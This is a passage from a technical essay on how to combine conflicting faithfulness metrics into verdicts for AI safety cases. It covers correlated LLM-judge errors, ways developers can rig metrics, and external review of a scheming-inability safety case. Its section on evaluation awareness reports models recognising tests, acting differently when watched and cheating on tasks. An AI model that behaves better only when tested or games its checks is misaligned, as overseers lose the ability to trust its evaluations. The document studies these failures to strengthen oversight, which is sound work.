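| 76% | 2 | 6 | 8 |

At a 75% threshold, only DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, GPT-OSS-120B and Step-3.5-Flash pass on all three. Step clears the threshold under Sonnet by 0.3 points and DeepSeek-R1 misses it by 0.2, but the sampling error on each rate is about 3 points either way. A reviewer who presumes that a system is unsafe can require the whole margin of error to lie above the threshold, in which case only DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and GPT-OSS pass on all three.

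The middle column's stability is misleading because any model that clears the mark under the regex detector automatically clears it under the pipeline too, which gives it two votes. The column contains exactly the six models that the detector passes by itself, and three of them (DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B) fail under Sonnet.

A model should also meet the standard on the kind of case the claim covers. Sonnet's rate for sycophancy hints is only 53.9%, so a model could reach 75% overall and still fail to disclose most of its deference to users.

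### Metrics as evidence

Counting passes treats every result as a vote of equal worth. But whether a tool is faithful enough for a claim is a matter of fact, and a result is evidence about that fact only so far as faithful tools get it more often than unfaithful ones do. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | faithful) / P(result | unfaithful)

Here "faithful" means faithful enough for the claim. Suppose each of three metrics passes 80% of faithful tools and 30% of unfaithful ones, and the prior probability that the tool is faithful is 0.5. Two metrics pass the tool and one fails it. If the metrics err independently, the probability of those results is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for a faithful tool and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 for an unfaithful one. The probability that the tool is faithful is then 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.063), or about 0.67.

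Now suppose the two passes come from one test under two names. The second pass was bound to follow the first, so it adds no evidence. The figures become 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the probability falls to 0.43. The evidence now counts slightly against the tool, because a pass multiplies the odds by 2.67 while a fail divides them by 3.5.

| Results | All three independent | Two passes from one test |
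|---|---|---|
| Three passes | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Two passes, one fail | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Metrics that share only some of their errors give values between those in the two columns. The values also depend on the prior. If only one in five tools of this kind had proved faithful in past checks, three independent passes would give 0.83 instead of 0.95.

### What each error costs

A probability becomes a verdict once someone compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. Wrongly relying on a tool can let an unsafe model through. Wrongly rejecting it delays a release or forces the developer to use a more expensive method. If the first mistake costs *c* times as much as the second, and *p* is the probability that the tool is faithful, then relying on it has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *p*) and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p*. Relying is the cheaper choice only if

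*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

When *c* is 9, the threshold is 0.9. Both 0.67 and 0.43 fall below it, although a majority vote would have passed the tool in both cases. Three independent passes meet the threshold (0.95), but three passes fall short if two of them come from the same test (0.88).

With these error rates, the calculation therefore amounts to requiring all three metrics to pass. With five independent metrics, a single fail need not mean rejection, because four passes outweigh it and give 0.94. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a cruder way to favour caution, a rule that chooses one option only if a large majority supports it and otherwise defaults to the other. The encyclopedia says a presumption can justify treating the options unequally, as the presumption of innocence does in a trial. Safety cases start from the opposite presumption, that the system is unsafe, so rejection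 is the natural default.

The bar can be too high to reach when wrongly relying on the tool is much worse than wrongly rejecting it. If it is 999 times as bad, the bar is 0.999, and clearing it takes eight independent passes with no fails. Few developers have eight metrics for one claim, let alone eight that err independently. A wrong rejection also mostly harms the developer, while a wrong approval may mostly harm other people, which is a good reason not to let the developer set *c* alone.

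### Why diagnosticity cannot supply the rates

The 80% and 30% figures are invented, and real ones are scarce. A reviewer needs to know how often faithful tools clear the pass mark and how often unfaithful ones do. Researchers have published diagnosticity for many metrics, but it can't replace these two rates because it comes from comparing two explanations, and a reviewer usually has one tool and no rival known to be worse.

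A metric can have perfect diagnosticity and still be useless for deciding pass or fail. Suppose it scores faithful explanations 0.9 and unfaithful ones 0.8 on easy prompts, but 0.3 and 0.2 on hard prompts. It scores the faithful explanation higher on each prompt. With a pass mark of 0.5, however, every explanation passes on easy prompts and none passes on hard ones, so the result depends on the prompt's difficulty and not on whether the explanation is faithful.

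A pair of pass rates also doesn't determine a single diagnosticity figure, because the figure depends on how ties are counted. If a yes/no metric independently passes 80% of faithful explanations and 30% of unfaithful ones, it ranks the faithful one higher in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs and ties on another 38%. Its diagnosticity is 0.56 if ties count as errors and 0.75 if they count as half. The published pairs may also be easier to tell apart than real cases. In Zaman and Srivastava's fact-checking task, the unfaithful explanation cites a false fact planted in a different copy of the model, whereas a real tool's explanation may be right about most of a prompt and wrong about the few words that matter.

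A developer can estimate the rates by applying the pass mark to tools whose faithfulness is known, for instance on models with and without a planted dependence. Precise estimates require many cases. If 16 of 20 faithful tools and 6 of 20 unfaithful ones pass, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 58% to 92% and from about 15% to 52%. A pass might then multiply the odds that a tool is faithful by six or leave them almost unchanged. The developer should repeat the calculation with pessimistic rates and check whether the verdict changes.

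### The jury theorem and shared errors

Condorcet's jury theorem seems to offer a way around the missing rates. If jurors voting on a question of fact are each more likely to be right than wrong, whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three jurors and 90% with nine. If the metrics' errors are independent, a developer would only need to know that each metric is more likely to be right than wrong, whichever answer is true.

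A lenient pass mark alone can break the first condition. Suppose a metric passes 90% of faithful tools but also 60% of unfaithful ones. It still provides some evidence, but it is wrong about most unfaithful tools. A majority vote of nine such metrics with independent errors would pass 73% of unfaithful tools, so adding metrics makes the verdict on those tools worse.

The independence condition fails more often, and the clearest measurements come from panels of language models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To measure how much independent information the panel held, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

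*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72% of the items, barely more than the 71.8% its best member scored alone. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, instead of the 99.99% expected from independent judges. Some of these shared errors may be due to doubtful labels, since people disagreed a lot on a third of the items. But this is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall in accuracy, because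 Kohli found that differences in difficulty accounted for only 7% of it, or about 14% with a finer breakdown.

More accurate judges do not solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that pick the better of two responses. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, the three frontier models alone reached 93.3%, so more independent judges are useful only if they are also accurate.

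Neither study tested faithfulness metrics, but many tests of written reasoning use language models as judges. Young's pipeline ends with a vote among three such judges, each from a different company. A reviewer should not count their agreement as three separate confirmations.

### When the model recognises the test

Metrics with different formulas can still fail together if they run on the same prompts. Suppose a tester deletes the obvious signs of a test, such as a heading with the word "benchmark", but the model still recognises the test because the scenario is implausible. It refuses as firmly as before. An invariance metric therefore shows no effect from deleting the signs. The attribution tool's scores of zero for those signs also get a perfect infidelity result on the same deletions. Both results support the false claim that refusals do not rely on signs of a test (feature X).

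This is a realistic worry. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its pre-deployment tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure counts runs in which the model raised the possibility, whether or not it concluded that it was in a test or behaved differently as a result.

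A model can detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier would score a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour is harder to establish. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. The auditors judged that an internal sense of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the choices changed. In another post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small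 and explicitly tentative experiment. Adding one line stating that the environment measures agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's rate only fell from 57% to 53%.

Other results point the opposite way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations with the same models in similar real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a wrong one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites work in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did, but it still calls test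 awareness the blind spot of every instrument that relies on behaviour.

A developer can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a fixed amount, since the direction of the error may differ between models. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it treats the test as having no real consequences. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model's outputs so often stated that it was in a test.

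A failure shared by every metric limits the probability that the Bayesian calculation can reach. Suppose test awareness makes every metric pass the tool in a share *q* of the cases where the tool is unfaithful. With a prior of 0.5, no number of passes can raise the probability that the tool is faithful above 1 / (1 + *q*). If *q* is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.83, so adding more metrics on those prompts can't meet a bar of 0.9. Meeting it takes evidence that test awareness doesn't distort. Real traffic is one source, although harmful requests are rare there. Another option is to alter the model's internal sense of being in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

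### Verdicts on linked claims

So far each metric has judged one statement. A safety case links several, and majority voting can contradict itself there even when every evaluation is consistent. Suppose the attribution tool supports the claim about feature X only if two premises are true: its zeros are correct for the known signs of a test, and that result extends to signs nobody listed. Three evaluations judge both premises:

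| | Correct for known signs | Extends to unlisted signs | Tool supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluation 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it can arise in a court of three judges. The tool passes under a premise-based procedure, which counts votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results, but fails under a conclusion-based procedure, which counts only votes on the conclusion.

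Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule for judging two premises and their conjunction can meet all four of these conditions: it handles every combination of consistent judgements, always returns a complete and consistent set of verdicts, gives every evaluation equal weight, and treats every statement in the same way.

The table above proves this for three evaluations. If all evaluations and all statements count alike, the verdict on a statement can depend only on how many evaluations support it. Two evaluations support each premise, and two support the denial of the conclusion. If two are enough, the rule accepts both premises and denies the conclusion that follows from them. If two are not enough, the rule rejects the first premise and must accept its denial, which only one evaluation supports. The rule must then also accept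 the conclusion, since one evaluation supports it too, but the conclusion cannot be true when the first premise is false.

Each procedure avoids the problem by giving up a different condition. The premise-based procedure treats premises and conclusions differently. The conclusion-based procedure returns no verdict on the premises. This is a serious loss for a safety case, because a reviewer who can't see which step failed can't ask for it to be repaired. The conclusion-based procedure also requires every evaluation to judge the whole argument, whereas most metrics test only one step. A removal metric on known signs, for example, doesn't cover unlisted ones. The premise-based procedure therefore suits a safety case better.

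However, it lets more bad arguments through. Suppose each evaluation is right about each premise 70% of the time, with independent errors, and that before the evaluations, both premises being true is as likely as exactly one being false.

| Rule | Accepts if both are true | Accepts if one is false | Probability that both are true, once accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on each premise | 61% | 17% | 0.78 |
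| Majority on the conclusion | 49% | 11% | 0.81 |
| All three accept both premises | 12% | 0.9% | 0.93 |

Only unanimity meets a threshold of 0.9, and under unanimity the two procedures always give the same verdict. But unanimity also rejects most good arguments, so evaluations this weak are hardly worth running. The standard for each premise matters more here than the choice of procedure.

A developer should therefore keep the premise-based structure and raise the threshold for accepting each premise. If two premises each have a probability of 0.9, the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of 0.8, because the premises' chances of being false may add up. Raising each premise to 0.95 raises that guarantee to 0.9. Longer arguments need even higher thresholds, because ten premises could each be accepted by nine of ten evaluations without any evaluation accepting all ten.

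### When another test is worth more than another rule

A developer whose results don't meet the bar can look for a better way to combine them or gather new evidence. In decision theory, the value of a new test is how much it is expected to improve the outcome by changing the decision, so a test that could not change the decision has no value.

In the earlier example, two independent passes and one fail gave a probability of 0.67, below the bar of 0.9. If the loss from a wrong rejection is 1, rejecting the tool now has an expected loss of 0.67. A pass on a fourth independent metric with the same error rates would raise the probability only to 0.84. The developer would reject the tool whatever the result, so the fourth metric has no value by itself.

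A fourth and a fifth together do have value, because two more passes would bring the probability to 0.94. The saving is the chance of rescuing a faithful tool, minus the cost of sometimes relying on an unfaithful one:

0.67 × 0.64 − 9 × 0.33 × 0.09 ≈ 0.16

A single more accurate test, which passes 90% of faithful tools and 5% of unfaithful ones, would be worth 0.45 by the same calculation. No test can be worth more than 0.67, since that is the expected loss from rejecting now. If a wrong rejection would cost the developer $1 million, the more accurate test is worth buying for up to about $450,000.

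A new combining rule cannot produce such a gain, because Bayes's rule already uses everything in the three results once the error rates and overlaps are known. Switching to a majority vote would turn the fail into a pass, but only by ignoring the consequences of a wrong verdict. Data on panels of judges support this. Kohli found that established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. When Hossain and colleagues built a program to choose among several combining rules, it chose plain majority voting on all eight new datasets they tested.

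Analysis is the better use of effort when the verdict depends on how much the existing metrics overlap. Three passes give a probability of 0.95 if the metrics are independent and 0.88 if two are duplicates, so the developer should first check whether the metrics make the same errors on cases with known answers. These cases also improve the error-rate estimates. Hossain and colleagues recommend using the same kind of small trusted set to choose the combining rule before applying it to new data.

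Otherwise the money should go to a test that fails for different reasons than the existing metrics. In Kohli's study, the last four of the nine judges together added only 0.2 of an independent vote. Another removal metric on the same prompts would probably add as little to the evidence on feature X. Comparing refusals in tests with refusals in real use would cost more, but it could reveal a dependence that no metric detected on the test prompts.

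## Guarding the verdict against manipulation

The calculations so far take the metrics' results as given. But the developer seeking approval usually picks the metrics, runs them and writes up the results, and can steer the verdict at each step without falsifying a score.

The best-known theorem about manipulation concerns voters who lie. Suppose three evaluators rank four tools and combine their rankings with the Borda count. One ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. Tool B wins by 8 points to 7. If the first evaluator ranks B last instead, B drops to 6 points and A wins. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that such opportunities are almost unavoidable. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (Yoshimura, 2026) states that, with three or more alternatives and voters who may have any preferences, a rule is a dictatorship if every alternative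 can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting.

The theorem matters mainly when people grade several tools and some graders have a favourite. It is about voters who misreport their views to get a result they prefer, and metrics have no preferences. It also requires at least three possible outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a pass/fail verdict. In a majority vote on whether to pass a tool, no evaluator can gain by voting against their own view.

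Two other branches of social choice theory describe the developer's position better. One studies control, in which the person running an election adds or removes voters or candidates. The other studies bribery, in which someone pays voters to change their ballots. Here, the equivalent of bribery is tuning a tool until a metric ranks it higher.

### What the developer can choose

The simplest way to steer a verdict is to choose the metrics after seeing their results. Young's three classifiers can be used in seven combinations. Under the Borda count, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale wins in four combinations and Qwen3.5-27B in the other three, so a developer who favoured Qwen would only have to leave out the Sonnet classifier.

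Selective reporting does even more damage to a pass/fail verdict. Suppose again that each metric passes 80% of faithful tools and 30% of unfaithful ones, and that their errors are independent. Three passes out of three raise the probability that a tool is faithful from 0.5 to 0.95. If the developer instead runs ten such metrics and reports three that passed, the probability rises only to 0.62. This is because an unfaithful tool has a 62% chance of passing at least three of the ten, and a faithful tool almost always does. The two reports look identical, though a reviewer might notice that a standard metric is missing or that one of the three has little to do with the claim.

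A developer can manipulate a majority vote or an average by adding favourable metrics or dropping unfavourable ones. If every metric has to pass, adding favourable ones doesn't help, and the developer would have to drop the metric that failed to get a passing verdict.

Every rule can be manipulated through the choice of settings, because every rule takes the scores as given. Shanklin and colleagues identify three components that make a useful checklist: which altered inputs the tester uses, how the tester marks each comparison, and how the marks are combined into one number. Trying ten settings of one metric and reporting the best is much like doing the same with ten metrics. In that case, the reviewer would see an unusual, unexplained value, such as perturbing exactly 12 features.

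Weights affect the verdict only under rules that use them, and even then they can't reverse every comparison. Suppose tool A scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two metrics, and tool B scores 0.6 and 0.7. Under a weighted average, A wins if the first metric gets more than 40% of the weight. But a tool that scores worse than a rival on both metrics loses under any positive weights. A reviewer should ask what range of weights gives the same verdict, and be suspicious if the chosen weights lie just inside that range. The same applies to pass marks and veto thresholds.

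Under the Borda count, the mean win rate, min-max scaling and TOPSIS, adding a third tool can reverse the order of two others. Pairwise majority is safer. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) sets out which kinds of election control, such as adding or removing candidates, work against it. Adding candidates can never turn a loser into the Condorcet winner, because it still loses to whichever candidate beat it before. Removing that candidate can make the loser win, and adding candidates can stop the current winner from winning. The same holds for approval voting, in which each voter says yes or no to every candidate, as when a developer counts how many metrics each tool passes. A reviewer would see if the list had been padded with weak or near-identical tools, or if it lacked an obvious competitor. An absolute pass mark avoids the problem because a tool's result doesn't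 depend on its rivals.

Finally, the developer can choose the rule for combining the metrics. On Young's data, that choice determines whether Qwen or DeepSeek ranks higher. A reviewer can try the other rules in minutes, but only with the full table of scores rather than just the final ranking.

### How many tests a developer has to tune for

A developer can also tune the tool to the evaluation without changing the evaluation itself. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) studies this on language-model leaderboards, where a developer can train a model on the test data for some of the tasks. It treats tasks as voters and models as candidates. Training on a task is then a form of shift bribery, in which someone pays a voter to move one candidate up the ballot and leave the others in the same order. In this model, each voter's price is the same however far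 the candidate moves, so the developer may as well move it to first place on that ballot.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated, for every model on a leaderboard, the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on for it to rank first. They assumed that training gives a perfect score on the chosen tasks and doesn't affect the others. They used 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the median over all models.

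| Rule | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed | MMLU models that can lead with five subjects or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 14% |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 5% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 5% |

The mean is easy to move because large gains on a few weak tasks count in full. If a model averages 0.60 over 57 tasks and the leader averages 0.75, the model has to gain 57 × 0.15 = 8.55 points in total to catch up. Gaining 0.55 on each of 16 tasks is enough.

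Under pairwise majority, training on any 29 of the 57 subjects always works, because the model then comes first on more than half of them. The typical model needs all 29. On BIG-Bench Hard, the typical model needs 12 of the 24 tasks, which is again the most any model could need, because matching a rival on half the tasks is enough. Both maximums are the same under the median score.

The mean win rate is harder to move because coming first on a task pushes a strong rival down by only one place. If the leader beats 90% of the other models on every task and the target otherwise beats half of them, the target has to come first on about 80% of the tasks to catch up.

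The last column includes the model that already leads. For pairwise majority and the mean win rate, it shows five per cent of 22 models, which is one model, so no other model could take the lead with five subjects. Two others could under the mean, and one other could under the median.

The calculation favours the developer, as Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge, because leaked test data may raise scores only partly and may harm performance elsewhere. The percentages also don't carry over to a handful of faithfulness metrics. Suppose the developer of OLMo-3.1-32B, one of the models in Young's table, trained it to include one of the regex detector's patterns in all its reasoning. The model would score 100% with the detector and therefore also with the pipeline, so a single change would gain it two votes from near-duplicate metrics. If Sonnet's rate stayed at 81.0%, the model would win the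 pairwise majority vote and also the Borda count, by 31 points to DeepSeek's 29. It would lose narrowly only on the mean, the weakest rule on MMLU, with 93.7 to DeepSeek's 94.0.

The mean win rate resists tuning best on both leaderboards, but a developer who can choose the rival models may be able to change the result without tuning. On Young's data, removing five models was enough to put Qwen ahead of DeepSeek. HELM, the suite that supplied the MMLU scores, originally used the mean win rate because its tests have different units. According to Gordienko and colleagues, its 2025 leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, used mean scores instead, partly because win rates depend on the models compared and are sensitive to small changes in score. No rule in the table protects against both tuning and the choice of rivals.

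### Hard to compute, easy with five metrics

Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This difficulty gives little protection here, though theorists have long hoped it would deter manipulators. Five metrics have only 32 subsets, so a developer can try them all in a spreadsheet. Even for 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues found the exact minimum for every model with standard optimisation software. A developer who doesn't need the exact minimum can use a fast method that, when all tasks take equal effort, never needs more than one and a half times the minimum number of tasks plus one.

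Control has the same weakness. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (Zhou, Wang and Guo, 2024) shows that it is NP-hard to work out which voters or candidates to add or remove to make a favourite win. Choosing the candidates remains NP-hard even when the number of voters is fixed. But the difficulty depends on a long list of candidates, and a developer deciding which of ten optional rivals to include has only 1,024 combinations to try. Stopping a particular candidate from winning is computationally easy even in large elections.

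### High scores without faithfulness

Several experiments show that tuning a tool to a metric does not necessarily make the tool more faithful. When it does, there is no reason to object to the tuning.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited the way comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a model on cut-down texts that look unlike ordinary ones. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that recognises such texts and changes the classifier's confidence on them. The predictions and explanations for ordinary film reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness of explanations based on attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Words highlighted at random scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best real tool scored 0.38 without it. A reviewer who saw only the scores would have no warning, but one who checked the underlying confidences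 would see a large difference. Without the highlighted words, the original model's confidence averaged 78%, and the wrapped model's was below 5%.

That trick requires a developer who sets out to deceive, but an explanation tool with too much freedom can also produce high scores. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a tool that tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The tool learns a map between the network's internal activity and the algorithm's variables, then swaps in activity from another input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With a sufficiently flexible map, the score reached 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task, while a linear map came close to 100% only on a fully trained model.

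The scores came from examples that the map had not seen in training, so testing on fresh data would not have exposed the problem, but running the tool on a random network would have. A developer who tries more and more flexible maps until the score is high enough may sincerely believe the result.

Training a model to explain itself carries a similar risk. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which proposes its own faithfulness metrics, warns that models trained on such metrics could learn to score well with explanations that just list words. It also describes a model that explains itself faithfully except where human annotators would disapprove of its real reasons. That pattern would damage a safety case most, because the average score could stay high while the explanations failed on the cases that matter.

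Sun and colleagues offer a milder example with written reasoning. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B to do well on Early Answering and another on Filler Tokens, then merged the two. On one dataset, the merged model's Early Answering score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, Filler Tokens from 0.15 to 0.38 and Adding Mistakes from 0.10 to 0.23. But its Paraphrasing result moved further from the ideal of zero, from −0.022 to −0.040. The gains may still be real, since a model that depends more on its reasoning may also react more when someone rewords it. But a reviewer who saw only the first three metrics would not know that the Paraphrasing result needed explaining.

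### When a median of grades resists misreporting

People often grade tools too, as when several outside teams each give a tool a mark from 0 to 100. If each team wants the final grade to be as close as possible to its own honest assessment, its preferences are single-peaked, with the peak at that assessment.

If the final grade is the median, no team can gain by misreporting. For example, if five teams give grades of 55, 60, 62, 70 and 90, the median is 62. The team that gave 70 would like a higher result, but raising its grade to 100 would leave the median at 62, and lowering it below 62 would move the median further from 70. If the final grade were the mean, the same team could raise it from 67.4 to 73.4 by reporting 100.

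Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 which rules have this property. As *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) states the theorem, it covers rules that use only each voter's reported ideal and can return any outcome. If preferences are single-peaked and the rule treats all voters alike, misreporting never pays under exactly one class of rules. They take the median of the voters' reports together with some fixed grades set in advance, one fewer than the number of voters. The fixed grades let a reviewer choose a more cautious rule, as this table shows for five teams:

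| Fixed grades | Final grade | Other reports a team must know to misreport safely |
|---|---|---|
| Two 0s and two 100s | Median | 3 |
| Three 0s and one 100 | Second-lowest | 2 |
| Four 0s | Lowest | 1 |

The last column concerns teams whose preferences are not single-peaked. A team might prefer a clear pass or a clear fail to a middling grade that leads to months of further tests. Moulin's guarantee then no longer holds. Yoshimura calculates how many other reports someone must know before a false report can help them with no risk of hurting them. For the median with an odd number of voters, this is just over half the number of voters, and under some mild conditions no rule of its kind requires more. The cautious versions require fewer. Teams should therefore submit their grades without seeing one another's, especially if the lowest grade decides.

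Even under the theorem, a team that wants approval will report 100, because that is its ideal result. The median limits the effect of this bias but doesn't remove it. If the team that gave 55 reported 100 instead, the result would rise from 62 to 70, the next grade up. Three biased teams out of five could set the result, and duplicate metrics can do the same. In Young's table, Qwen's median is 97.5% and DeepSeek's is 94.4%, because the regex detector and the pipeline outnumber Sonnet.

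### Safeguards and their costs

The developer can commit to the metrics, settings, weights, rivals and rule before seeing any results. In the example with ten metrics, naming the three in advance restores the probability of 0.95. This works only if the developer hasn't already run the metrics privately. Requiring new prompts helps against lucky results, but one private run is enough to reveal a metric that reliably favours the tool. Advance commitment also doesn't prevent tuning, and it gives the developer an exact target to tune for.

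The main drawback of this commitment is that the developer can no longer correct a bad metric. A developer who had promised to reject any tool that failed on monotonicity, which gave most explanations a zero in Saifullah and colleagues' tests, would have to reject nearly every tool, good or bad. But if the developer can drop a metric whenever it seems faulty, the commitment does little to prevent manipulation, because someone will nearly always find fault with a metric that gives an unwelcome result.

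A reasonable compromise is to commit to the test for the metrics as well. Before anyone scores the tool, each metric has to detect a planted dependence and distinguish good explanations from random ones, and any metric that fails is dropped. If someone later finds a fault in a metric, a person who hasn't seen the tool's scores should decide whether it is serious, and the developer should report the verdict with and without that metric. This takes more time, and some bad metrics will still pass.

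Reviewers can best protect against tuning by keeping one or more metrics secret until the tool is final. These held-out metrics should differ in kind from the known ones, as Paraphrasing did in the merged model. Still, a rise on a held-out metric is hard to interpret. When Sun and colleagues trained models on the forgetting metric, the text-based metrics improved in 47 of 55 configurations, which could reflect real progress or a shared weakness.

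If a metric is secret, the developer can't object in advance that it tests the wrong claim, or use it to improve the tool. A pass also becomes weaker evidence as the developer makes more attempts. Suppose an unfaithful tool has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer submits five unfaithful versions and their results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one passes. The reviewer therefore has to limit the number of attempts or keep finding new metrics, and sound metrics for a given claim are scarce.

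An independent evaluator could choose the metrics instead. It has less reason to favour the tool, so it can start from the claim. It needs a budget, time to understand the tool and, for circuits, access to the model's internals. A developer that selects and pays the evaluator can look for a lenient one, much as it could have looked for a lenient metric. The evaluator can also be wrong, so the developer should have a chance to object to its choices before the results are known.

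It takes less work to agree on a pool of metrics and draw some at random once the tool is final. If the developer has tuned the tool to three metrics in a pool of nine and the reviewer draws three, there is a 23% chance that the draw includes at least two of the metrics the developer tuned for. However, all nine must test the claim, and the draw could leave out the best one.

Publishing all results, including those from metrics the developer dropped, lets others try different rules, weights and lists of rivals. It is the easiest safeguard against selective reporting, but readers can't see a run that the developer never recorded. An automatic log that the developer can't edit would help, though with some loss of confidentiality. Only the reviewer should see prompts that may be too dangerous to publish, such as requests for help with weapons. Publication also reveals the held-out metrics, so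 the reviewer should release them only after the verdict and find new ones for the next version of the tool.

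## Writing the verdict into the safety case and reviewing it

A reviewer who did not watch the developer choose and run the metrics can rely only on the safety case. The developer therefore has to present the verdict on a tool there in enough detail for the reviewer to dispute it, along with the results that conflict with the verdict.

### Interpretability in published safety cases

A recent AI safety case template by Lee and colleagues lists seven families of evidence, including "mechanistic" evidence, which would include findings about a model's internals. They also warn that nobody can yet interpret the internal mechanisms of large neural networks in causal terms, so developers who use this category still have to argue that their interpretability tool is faithful. Google DeepMind's public safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro instead relies heavily on behavioural tests, in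 which testers give the model tasks and record whether it succeeds.

There was probably no standard rule for combining conflicting faithfulness metrics in early 2025. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, knew of no standardised guidelines even for the wider problem of how frontier AI developers should assess confidence in a safety case. It is unclear whether any developer has since published such a rule. Some may have one in a risk report or an internal procedure, so a reviewer should ask.

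### An outside review of DeepMind's case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the Gemini case for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). According to the case, such harm would require the model to have both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and it lacks at least one.

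The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed. They found only weak support for the claim that matters for safety, that the model lacks these abilities in deployment. Evidence about an interpretability tool can give similarly weak support to a claim that extends to unlisted signs of a test.

The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty code. Neither incident involved any stealth. (The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion, but CrowdStrike's does not.)

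DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a step in a safety case. The developer must answer each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. DeepMind called its defeaters important but did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable, and the reviewers did not think anyone could accept them on that basis. A safety case would have the same fault if it only listed the metrics that conflict with its verdict.

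The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they applied the stricter standard. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind.

### Whether confidence should have a number

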